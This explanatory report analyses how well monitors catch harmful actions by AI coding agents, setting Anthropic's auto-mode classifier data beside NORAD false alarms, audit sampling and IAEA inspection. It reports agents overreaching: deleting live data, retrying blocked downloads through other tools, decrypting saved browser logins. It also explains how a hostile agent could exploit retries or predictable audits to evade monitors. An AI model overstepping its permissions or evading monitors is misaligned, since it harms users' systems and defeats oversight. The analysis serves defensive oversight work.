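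Developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as large a share as the testers did to match the classifier, so the classifier probably outperforms a typical user outside the study too. The 13.6 percent is much less reliable as an estimate of how well people review agents in general, and Anthropic does not apply it to careful reviewers. In March it wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully.

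Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison, and a monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The March false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent can't be used instead, because Anthropic had since changed the classifier. The model that runs it may have changed too, since it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and the current default is Sonnet 5. The rise from 83 percent caught in March to 89 percent in August doesn't demonstrate progress either, because the first test used real overreach, often with ambiguous permission, and the second used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

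### Harm in real sessions

A staged test can't measure how often harm happens in practice, so Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline, an automatic screening system, had flagged for review. All came from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

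Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be worse. If the pipeline flagged equal numbers, auto mode would have less than half as much serious harm. The published figures are consistent with both cases. They also exclude any harm in sessions the pipeline never flagged.

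Users also chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would raise the manual figure however well they reviewed commands. Many users had set standing rules that approve whole classes of commands, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. The result is consistent with the tester study but is weaker evidence that the classifier prevents harm.

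### How far the rates move in other tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not, and examined the 253 of the agent's actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions (95 percent interval, 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

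Part of the gap arose because the fixed rules let 93 of the 253 actions run without reaching the classifier. But on the 160 actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Both error rates were far higher than Anthropic's, so a different threshold can't explain the difference.

Ji and colleagues attribute the high miss rate to a different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's own account of its misses supports them. If the classifier fails mostly when it is unclear what the user has permitted, it will fail often on a test made up of such cases. The 17 percent and 81 percent figures would then describe the same monitor on different work, and an operator needs to know which kind of work the agent's own tasks resemble.

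The agent's behaviour also depends on the test. In one experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing a declaration of consent from otherwise matched tasks raised the share of Claude Code runs with overreach from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. A developer who tested with the declaration in place would have concluded there was no overreach to catch. The 17.1 percent figure is a rate of attempts, so its closeness to Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate is a coincidence.

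A perfect score still leaves uncertainty about the true rate. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 percent by the 3/*n* rule. If ten runs of one scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4 percent.

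The same test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success, so nearly all the measured resistance came from the models, not the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's report, the developer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison also noted that the classifier had let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

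### From overreach to sabotage

Most of these figures cover behaviour milder than sabotage. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overreach, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and misalignment. It tuned the classifier to the first two because it had real examples of them. In March it reported that it was not seeing misaligned behaviour in practice.

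Overreach is a fair substitute for sabotage in that the classifier does not receive the agent's reasoning, so it has to assess a deletion by its effects and by what the user authorised, whatever the motive. But an overreaching agent does not try to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, so the classifier would probably catch an equally capable agent that meant harm less often.

Anthropic came closest to measuring deliberate harm in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo withheld some attacks so that Anthropic could not tune the classifier on them. On these, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier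 version had caught. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 percent as the miss rate in real use. It does not report whether false alarms rose.

Letting an agent continue after a block also suits overreach better than sabotage. An overreaching agent can usually find an acceptable route, but a hostile one would get another chance to do harm. If a hostile agent made only harmful attempts, each with an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the limit of three blocks in a row would raise its chance of at least one success from 17 percent to 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 percent.

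OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 percent of synthetic overreaching actions, but Trębacz and colleagues write that it should not be understood as protection against a scheming model, which hides its intentions while pursuing its own aims. Such a model might make a request look harmless, or do damage through actions the reviewer does not check.

Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious than its headline comparison. At launch in March, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended that users keep running the agent in isolated environments because the classifier reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its current documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

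### A checklist for published catch rates

1. How did the testers obtain the harmful acts? If they collected acts that someone had already noticed, the sample leaves out the ones that nobody did.
2. How many harmful acts were there, and how many different ones? Work out the interval, or use 3/*n* if there were no misses.
3. What was the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and does it count all actions or only those the monitor examined?
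4. Who decided which acts were harmful, and could they have been wrong?
5. Did the developer tune the monitor on the acts used to test it?
6. What share of the agent's actions does the monitor never examine?
7. Is the tested version the one in use now?
8. Was the agent careless, or was it trying to get past the monitor? If it was trying, did a catch end the session?
9. Has anyone without a stake in the product repeated the test on work like the operator's own?

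## Choosing a false-alarm rate

Anthropic's March tests compared two settings of the same classifier. The lenient setting runs both stages, catching 83 percent of overreaching actions and raising false alarms on 0.4 percent of harmless ones. The strict setting runs only the first stage, catching 93.4 percent but raising false alarms on 8.5 percent. Which setting is better depends on how rare harmful actions are and how bad each kind of error is, which these percentages don't show.

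### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a monitor examines an act and finds some evidence *x*, such as a suspicion score or an unusual command. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from letting a harmful act through instead of flagging it. Let *A* be the cost of a false alarm, the extra loss from flagging a harmless act instead of letting it through. On average, flagging is the cheaper choice when

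P(harmful | *x*) × *M* > P(harmless | *x*) × *A*

Here P(harmful | *x*) is the probability that the act is harmful, given the evidence. Operators rarely know it directly, but Bayes' rule splits it into two parts that they can estimate separately:

P(harmful | *x*) / P(harmless | *x*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *L*

The base rate is *p*. The likelihood ratio, *L*, is P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless), or how many times more often this evidence turns up among harmful acts than among harmless ones. Combining the two lines gives the rule. Flag the act when

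*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*A* / *M*)

The first factor on the right is the number of harmless acts for every harmful one. The second is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

For example, suppose 20 percent of harmful acts send data to an unfamiliar server, and 0.1 percent of harmless acts do. The likelihood ratio is 200. If one act in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 100, so the operator should flag an act that sends data to an unfamiliar server. If only one act in a million is harmful, the right-hand side is about 1,000, and the operator should let the same act through.

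### A million actions a day

Suppose that a company's agents perform a million actions a day and that ten of them are harmful.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| False alarms | 4,000 | 85,000 |
| False alarms per catch | about 480 | about 9,100 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting catches about one more harmful action a day and adds 81,000 false alarms. The move is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 78,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. The strict setting flags an additional 10.4 percent of all harmful actions and 8.1 percent of all harmless ones, so the average likelihood ratio of the extra flagged actions is only about 1.3, which is weak evidence of harm.

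The lenient setting is much easier to justify, because it is better than having no monitor once a miss is about 480 times as bad as a false alarm. It remains the best of the three choices until that ratio reaches 78,000.

Whether 78,000 is a high threshold depends mostly on what happens after a false alarm. If each false alarm costs 5 cents in computing and delay, the strict setting is worthwhile when a miss costs more than $3,900. Some misses would easily cost more than that. Anthropic reports that its classifier once stopped an agent from deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used for AI. But if a person spends half an hour on each false alarm, at $100 an hour, the strict setting is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than $3.9 million.

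The figure of 78,000 is also rough. The strict setting's advantage comes from five or six actions out of 52, and if the true gain were 5 percentage points instead of 10.4, the break-even ratio would be about 162,000. The base rate is even less certain, because nobody knows how often agents attempt sabotage. If one action in a million were harmful, instead of ten in a million, the ratio would be about 780,000.

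### Capping false alarms instead

An operator who can't estimate the base rate or the costs can set a maximum false-alarm rate and look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the best test under such a cap flags every act whose likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. The cost-based rule has the same form, but its constant depends on the base rate and the costs instead of the cap.

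The operator needs only harmless actions to set the threshold, and those are plentiful. For a cap of 0.4 percent, the operator could score 10,000 ordinary actions and place the threshold so that only 40 of them exceed it, then measure the catch rate on staged harmful acts. Choosing a cap still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. An operator who caps false alarms at 1 percent, for example, rules out the strict setting, and so acts as if a miss does less harm than 78,000 false alarms.

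*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) uses this approach to compare monitors that watch AI agents for misuse. It caps false alarms at 10 percent and measures how much harm each monitor catches. It avoids the F1 score, a common summary of a monitor's performance, because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases in the test, and misuse is common in a benchmark built to study it but rare in real use.

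F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses). The table shows F1 for the two settings, first on a test in which half the actions are harmful and then on the company's million actions.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, half of actions harmful | 99.5% | 91.7% |
| F1, half of actions harmful | 0.91 | 0.93 |
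| Precision, 10 in a million harmful | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| F1, 10 in a million harmful | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

On the balanced test, F1 is higher for the strict setting. At the company, it is almost 20 times as high for the lenient setting as for the strict one, although each setting has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate in both tests. F1 also gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which few operators would accept for sabotage. Low precision can also make a monitor look less informative than it is. With the lenient setting, only one flag in about 480 is correct, but a flag raises the chance that an action is harmful about 200-fold, from one in 100,000.

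A cap on false alarms can apply to single actions or to whole transcripts of an agent's work. Pramod and colleagues count by transcript, so a harmless transcript with even one flag is a false alarm. If a transcript contains 50 actions and false alarms are independent, a cap of 10 percent per transcript allows only about 0.2 percent per action, and the false-alarm rate is higher than that even at the lenient setting. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include at least one block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the March false-alarm rate, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 percent chance of a block, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

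Pramod and colleagues also count a catch only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the harm. Lowering the threshold can only make the first flag earlier, so a more sensitive monitor may do worse on this measure. In one half of their benchmark, most monitors flagged 78 to 96 percent of harmful transcripts within the cap, but only 14 to 50 percent at the right time. The mistimed flags were almost always too early. This standard is demanding, because an early flag can still prevent the harm if the reviewer believes it.

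The operator should also test the threshold on data that wasn't used to choose it. When Pramod and colleagues did this for one model, its score for timely catches in that half of the benchmark fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

### Seven warning conferences a day

The American missile warning system of the late 1970s had to detect an event with a very low base rate, and either a missed attack or a false alarm could do enormous harm. Its satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave off similar heat. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the system for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the balance between catching every launch and overloading the staff with irrelevant signals as a continuing problem.

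The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, assessed the warnings. When a signal required a decision, officers at four command posts held a telephone conference at one of three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
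| Threat assessment | Senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers therefore held about seven conferences a day and met about a possible threat roughly twice a week. None of the signals came from an attack. The system could tolerate so many false alarms because nearly all of them took only a few minutes from officers who were already on shift.

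Under the cost-based rule, each level is a separate decision with its own value of *A*. Weak evidence justifies a telephone call between duty officers, but waking the president requires much stronger evidence. The base rate also rises from one level to the next, because the officers have already dismissed the least plausible signals.

Some precautions were worth taking on almost no evidence because a false alarm did little harm. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained one of them to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). American bombers no longer waited in the air with nuclear weapons, as some had in the 1950s and 1960s, so an attack could destroy them on the ground. Brown wrote that the Strategic Air Command therefore had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines wasted some fuel when the warning was false, but waiting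 too long could mean losing the bomber force.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed faults in NORAD's own computers. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and that software had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes as a distortion. Investigators could not reproduce the fault, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

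Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. But the satellites and radars also sent data directly to other command posts, and that data showed no missiles. According to Brown's explanation, which Odom forwarded for the president in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers noticed the mismatch within a minute and dismissed the attack in under six. Nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

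The second fault led to a stronger response. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. NORAD's staff told the command that they had no sign of a launch, but the command still sent its crews to their bombers to start the engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific was already preparing to launch, so it took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

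The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), it had already done so for six seconds on 28 May. It did so again on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

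One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was a minute away from calling the president when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive dates the alarm to November 1979, but McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, links it to the chip. June fits better, because Brzezinski remembered being woken at three in the morning and told first of about 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and on 3 June the screens showed 200 and then more than 2,000.

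Afterwards, NORAD gave its test message a separate format. The Strategic Air Command also raised its threshold for starting engines. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The repairs cost more than $16 million, according to 1985 testimony by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

Observers disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, since people had caught the computers' errors before anyone did anything irreversible. The GAO thought that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports Hart and Goldwater on the risk of a launch, but false alarms also caused harms that are harder to measure than fuel use. Brown worried that after repeated false alarms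 someone would ignore a real one. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing and raise their own alert, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Sagan argued that if relations with Moscow had been very tense, the same faults might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers. The cost-based rule partly supports such a reaction, because a higher probability of war justifies acting on weaker evidence. But a mistaken step is also more dangerous when the other side is watching for signs of attack, so an officer who considers only the higher probability will react too readily.

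Better sensors and software can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi warns that such systems may lack the political context needed to judge whether a real launch is a threat. In terms of the rule, software may improve the likelihood ratio, but people still have to judge the base rate.

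### Delaying the irreversible step

Graded conferences meant that early false alarms did little harm, but a mistake at the final level could still start a nuclear war. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a way to make that mistake reversible too. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, distinguishes four cases, according to whether an attack is real and whether the president launches at once. The two disastrous cases are failing to respond to a real attack and responding to a false alarm with missiles that nobody can recall. With only minutes to decide, an uncertain president could easily make either error.

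Winnefeld would add an option called "decide under attack". The president could order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. If the warning turned out to be false, the command system would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the response would go ahead.

Winnefeld's plan reverses the default of the 1958 bombers, which turned for home if they heard nothing. Once the president gives the order, the attack proceeds unless the president cancels it. A false warning could therefore still lead to war if the president gave the order and then died or lost contact with the forces before cancelling it. Winnefeld considers that combination far less likely than a president making the wrong choice under pressure.

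*Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, by Adam Lowther and Derek Williams in War on the Rocks, gives the main deterrence objection to waiting. As long as the United States might launch on warning, Russian planners can't know whether their warheads would hit missiles or empty silos. They have to try to destroy every silo at once, which takes a large part of their arsenal. If the United States gave up prompt launch, Russia could fire a first wave, check by satellite which silos had survived, and fire again at those. A first strike would need fewer weapons at the outset and might look more attractive.

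Lowther and Williams were responding to Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp, who wanted to end the option of prompt launch. Montoya and Kemp had estimated that 100 to 200 of the 400 American land-based missiles would survive a Russian strike, enough for the country to wait. The objection applies less to Winnefeld's plan because the president could still launch at once if certain of the attack. An enemy would also know that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The objection still has some force because an enemy who expected presidents to choose the delay would worry less that the missiles would launch before its strike hit the silos.

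How much this matters depends on whether submarines alone could deter an attack. McDonnell argues that they could destroy any attacker even if every bomber and land-based missile were lost, in which case it matters little for deterrence whether the silos survive. Lowther and Williams reply to this kind of argument that conventional weapons could destroy submarines in port and threaten those at sea. The cost-based rule requires both the risk of a surprise attack and the risk of a mistaken launch, and McDonnell also criticises the US government's 2018 review of nuclear policy for assuming that the first was serious without comparing it with the second.

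*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) proposes giving a president more time to decide by making command posts and communications able to survive an attack, while keeping weapons on alert. The president would then have less reason to launch early, and an enemy would have less hope of preventing retaliation. This should reduce the danger of a mistaken launch without weakening deterrence.

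### Letting a blocked agent try again

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually only has to retry after a false alarm. Anthropic instructs the blocked agent to respect the boundary instead of working around it.

Each false alarm causes this little disruption only while false alarms are rare, because a session is limited to 20 blocks. If no user is available when the agent reaches that limit, the process ends. An agent doing only harmless work would reach it after about 5,000 actions on average at the lenient setting, and after about 235 at the strict setting. The strict setting therefore makes false alarms more disruptive on average, as well as more frequent.

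Retrying also lacks the main advantage of Winnefeld's delay, which is that waiting shows whether the alarm was real. Within an hour of a missile warning, warheads have either landed or they haven't. When a blocked agent finds another route, nobody learns whether the block was correct. An operator could similarly delay irreversible actions for a few hours so that a person can cancel them. This would suit deleting old files, which is seldom urgent, better than a step that the rest of the task depends on.

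### When harmless behaviour changes

A blocked agent's retries can also set off other alarms. The security company Sophos recorded OpenAI's Codex trying to download a Python installer from Python's official website. Codex used a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads, and Sophos's software blocked the download. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another such tool, which a different rule blocked. Sophos had regarded this kind of switching as a sign of a live attacker, since a simple malicious script does not adapt.

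Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026. By number of machines affected, 56.2 percent of the blocks that coding agents triggered concerned access to stored credentials, and 28.8 percent concerned code-execution methods that attackers also use. In one example, an agent decrypted login data saved in a browser, almost certainly to automate a browsing session for its user. Sophos has a rule to stop this because thieves also decrypt saved logins.

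Sophos reports that some rules which used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on harmless agents too. This lowers the rules' likelihood ratios. Suppose a pattern of commands appears in 10 percent of intrusions and in one harmless session in a million. Its likelihood ratio is 100,000, so blocking it is easy to justify. If coding agents then start producing the pattern in one harmless session in 1,000, the ratio falls to 100. The rule catches as many intruders as before, but it may no longer be worth its false alarms.

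Sophos would loosen only some of these rules. It has already narrowed one, more than five years old, that flagged an odd way of formatting commands that agents now use innocently. It would keep blocking access to credentials, because that is risky whoever does it. The cost-based rule supports this distinction, since a missed password theft does far more harm than an interrupted browsing session. The Hacker News suggests exempting downloads and odd commands that come from a known agent's process or working folder. That exemption would also cover an agent that had been hijacked or was itself hostile.

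The June figures cover one company's customers in one week. They are shares of all blocks, so they do not give the false-alarm rate. Sophos describes the shift as still small. Its casework suggests human analysts face the problem too. Of 86 cases Sophos tagged for AI involvement in the year to June 2026, 34 were real attacks and 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off alarms. The other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

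A threshold that an operator set last year using 10,000 ordinary actions may no longer produce the same false-alarm rate. The operator can check by scoring a fresh sample whenever the agents or their tasks change, but someone has to confirm that the new sample is harmless. If it contains harmful actions, the operator may mistake them for false alarms and raise the threshold, which could let similar actions through.

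## Setting an audit budget

A flag is useful only if it leads to some action. After a flag in Claude Code, the agent usually tries again, but many operators will want a person to review at least the more serious flags. The number of audits these reviewers can complete then limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

### How many false alarms the auditors can handle

Let *N* be the number of acts an agent performs in a week and *B* the number that auditors can examine. With a base rate *p*, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the auditors can keep up only if

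*p* × *N* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *N* × *f* ≤ *B*

When harm is rare, the first term is tiny and 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the condition becomes approximately *f* ≤ *B*/*N*. The highest workable false-alarm rate is therefore about equal to the fraction of acts the operator can audit. In the example from the first section, with 10,000 acts and 100 audits a week, that limit is about 1 percent. The monitor's actual rate was 2 percent, and it produced 208 flags.

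The limit is much tighter for the company whose agents perform a million actions a day. Ten auditors who spend half an hour on each action can examine 160 in an eight-hour day, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.016 percent. At the lenient setting of Anthropic's classifier, the rate was 0.4 percent, or 25 times as high. At that rate, the company would have 4,000 false alarms a day and would need 250 auditors to examine them all.

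An operator with 208 flags and 100 audits a week has several options. If the auditors work through the flags in order, the queue grows by 108 a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits almost eleven weeks for its audit. If they audit 100 flags at random, the catch rate falls from 80 percent to about 38 percent, because they discard more than half of the monitor's correct flags. They could also examine all 208 by spending 14 minutes on each instead of 30, but they would miss more. This is probably the most tempting choice, because the records would show every flag as examined. The operator usually does better to raise the threshold until the monitor flags only the 100 most suspicious acts, which at least uses the monitor's ranking of the acts.

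The operator also needs some spare capacity. If flags average exactly 100 a week, the auditors will fall behind in nearly half of all weeks. If flags average 80 and arrive independently, they exceed 100 in only about 1 percent of weeks. But false alarms tend to arrive in clusters. When agents start using a new tool that resembles an attacker's, as Sophos observed, the number of flags can jump overnight.

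### Auditing at random

Auditing the most suspicious acts is by far the most efficient way to find the kinds of harm a monitor recognises. Auditors who examined every act that Anthropic's classifier flagged at its lenient setting would find 83 percent of the overreach, whereas the same number of random audits would find about 0.4 percent.

If auditors review only the acts a monitor flags, an act the monitor rates as harmless never reaches them, however often a hostile agent repeats it. Random audits can catch it because every act has the same chance of selection.

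If auditors examine a random share *q* of all acts, each harmful act goes unexamined with probability 1 − *q*. If the selections are independent, all *k* harmful acts go unexamined with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The table gives the share auditors must examine for a given chance of catching at least one.

| Harmful acts | Share to audit for a 50% chance | Share to audit for a 90% chance |
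|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.23% |

Random audits therefore work well against an agent that copies out a database one record at a time, but poorly against one that can do its harm in a single act. They also tend to find harm late. If auditors examine 11 percent of acts, an agent that keeps committing harmful acts will complete about eight, on average, before the first one they examine.

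The formula assumes that auditors recognise every harmful act they examine. If they recognise only 80 percent, *q* has to be multiplied by 0.8. A 90 percent chance of catching at least one of twenty harmful acts then requires auditing almost 14 percent of all acts, and a 90 percent chance of catching a single harmful act is impossible even if every act is audited.

The chance of an audit also depends on whether auditors select whole sessions or single commands. Sessions are easier to understand, but each counts as one selection. An agent that packs all twenty harmful acts into one session therefore faces an 11 percent chance of an audit, rather than the 90 percent it would face if auditors sampled each act separately.

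### Estimating what the monitor misses

Even an operator who trusts the monitor needs some random audits. Auditors who examine only flagged acts learn how many flags were correct, but they never see a miss, so they can't calculate the share of harmful acts the monitor catches. If the monitor missed an entire category of harm, the records would look the same as if that harm had never occurred.

Suppose the auditors put aside their other work for ten weeks to examine 1,000 of the 9,792 acts that the monitor did not flag in the earlier example, and they find nothing harmful. If 28 of the 9,792 were harmful, a sample of that size would miss all 28 about 5 percent of the time, so 28 is roughly the largest plausible number of harmful acts that the monitor missed. The monitor caught 8 harmful acts that week, so its catch rate could be as low as 8 out of 36, or 22 percent, although the true rate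 in the example is 80 percent.

That is a weak conclusion for ten weeks of work, and it gets weaker as harm becomes rarer. At the company with a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, the classifier misses fewer than two harmful actions a day. Auditors who examined a random 1 percent of all actions, or 10,000 a day, would find one of those misses about every two months.

Staged attacks measure the catch rate with much less auditing, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to stage. The random sample is meant to find kinds of harm nobody anticipated, and it can reveal a large failure quickly. If the monitor missed harm in 1 percent of acts, 300 random audits would find at least one case about 95 percent of the time.

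An operator can improve the sample by auditing some groups of acts more heavily than others and correcting for the difference afterwards. For example, auditors might examine 10 percent of the acts with middling suspicion scores and 0.5 percent of those with low scores. Each harmful act they find then counts as about 10 in the middling group and about 200 in the low group. The resulting estimate of the number of harmful acts is right on average, but finding a single harmful act in the low group can change it drastically.

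### Deterring a violator who weighs the odds

Audits can also prevent harm by making it a bad bet. Game theorists study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who might gain by breaking the rules. In the simplest version, a violator gains *g* if the inspector misses the violation and loses *L* if the inspector catches it. Obeying the rules brings neither gain nor loss. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the violator expects

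(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*

When *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*), this is negative, and a violator who compares the two options will obey. If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from success, the break-even chance of being caught is 10 percent. If the loss and the gain are equal, the inspector needs a chance above 50 percent of catching the violator.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this condition for arms control and applies a similar model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket pays nothing if no inspector comes and only the fine if one does. The break-even inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, or 1 in 20 for a fare of 2 and a fine of 40. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspection. Munich inspected at roughly the model's recommended rate, but in 1997 the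 city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

Avenhaus suggests that the inspections weren't truly random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, and the inspectors did not allow enough for differences in when and how often people travelled. An AI agent that could tell which sessions the auditors would examine would have the same advantage, so its real chance of being caught would be lower than the audit rate.

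False alarms also weaken deterrence, because parties who obey are sometimes punished too. If a party that obeys is accused with probability α and loses *F* each time, obeying has an expected loss of α*F*, and the break-even chance rises to (*g* + α*F*)/(*g* + *L*). With a gain of 1, a loss of 9, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a loss of 5 from each false alarm, the break-even chance rises from 10 to 15 percent.

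If everyone obeys, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, and anyone who expects this has a reason to violate. Avenhaus shows that obedience can be stable in the version of the game where the inspector commits to a policy in advance and announces it credibly. An operator could apply this by fixing the rate of random audits for a year, instead of reconsidering it after every month without a discovery.

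Deterrence assumes a violator who knows the chance of being caught, weighs it against the gain and has something to lose. A fare dodger may fit that description, but an overreaching agent does not, because it isn't trying to break any rule. A hostile agent might calculate, but nobody knows what it would count as a loss. If it were indifferent to being shut down, *L* would be zero and only certain detection would deter it. If it were planning one act of enormous value to it, the required chance of detection would also be close to 100 percent. Deterrence may therefore be a welcome side effect of auditing AI agents, but an operator has little basis for relying on it.

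### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors can't measure every container, so they calculate how many to measure from the chance of detection they want. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the formula

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

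*N* is the number of similar items in a group, and β is the acceptable chance of selecting none of the items the state has tampered with. *D* is the smallest number of items the state would have to tamper with to obtain the amount the inspectors are worried about. This is the random-audit formula solved for the sample size, with *D* in place of *k*. It is an approximation, because inspectors never measure the same item twice, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact calculation does.

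The agency commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. If a store had 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, a state would have to empty at least four to take 8 kilograms. To detect that loss, inspectors would measure 11, 32 or 88 containers, depending on the detection probability. If each container held 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and the inspectors would have to measure 40, 100 or 180.

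A state could also take a little from each of many containers. The inspectors would then be more likely to select a container with material missing, but less likely to notice the loss. The IAEA therefore divides the sample between methods, using quick measurements on many items to find empty containers and precise measurements on a few to find small losses. An auditor of AI agents faces the same choice between skimming many sessions for obvious sabotage and reading a few closely enough to find a subtle flaw in the code.

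The inspectors also extrapolate from the items they measured to the whole group, much as an operator would estimate misses from a random sample. They keep the false-alarm probability small, typically about 1 percent, to limit how many discrepancies they have to investigate.

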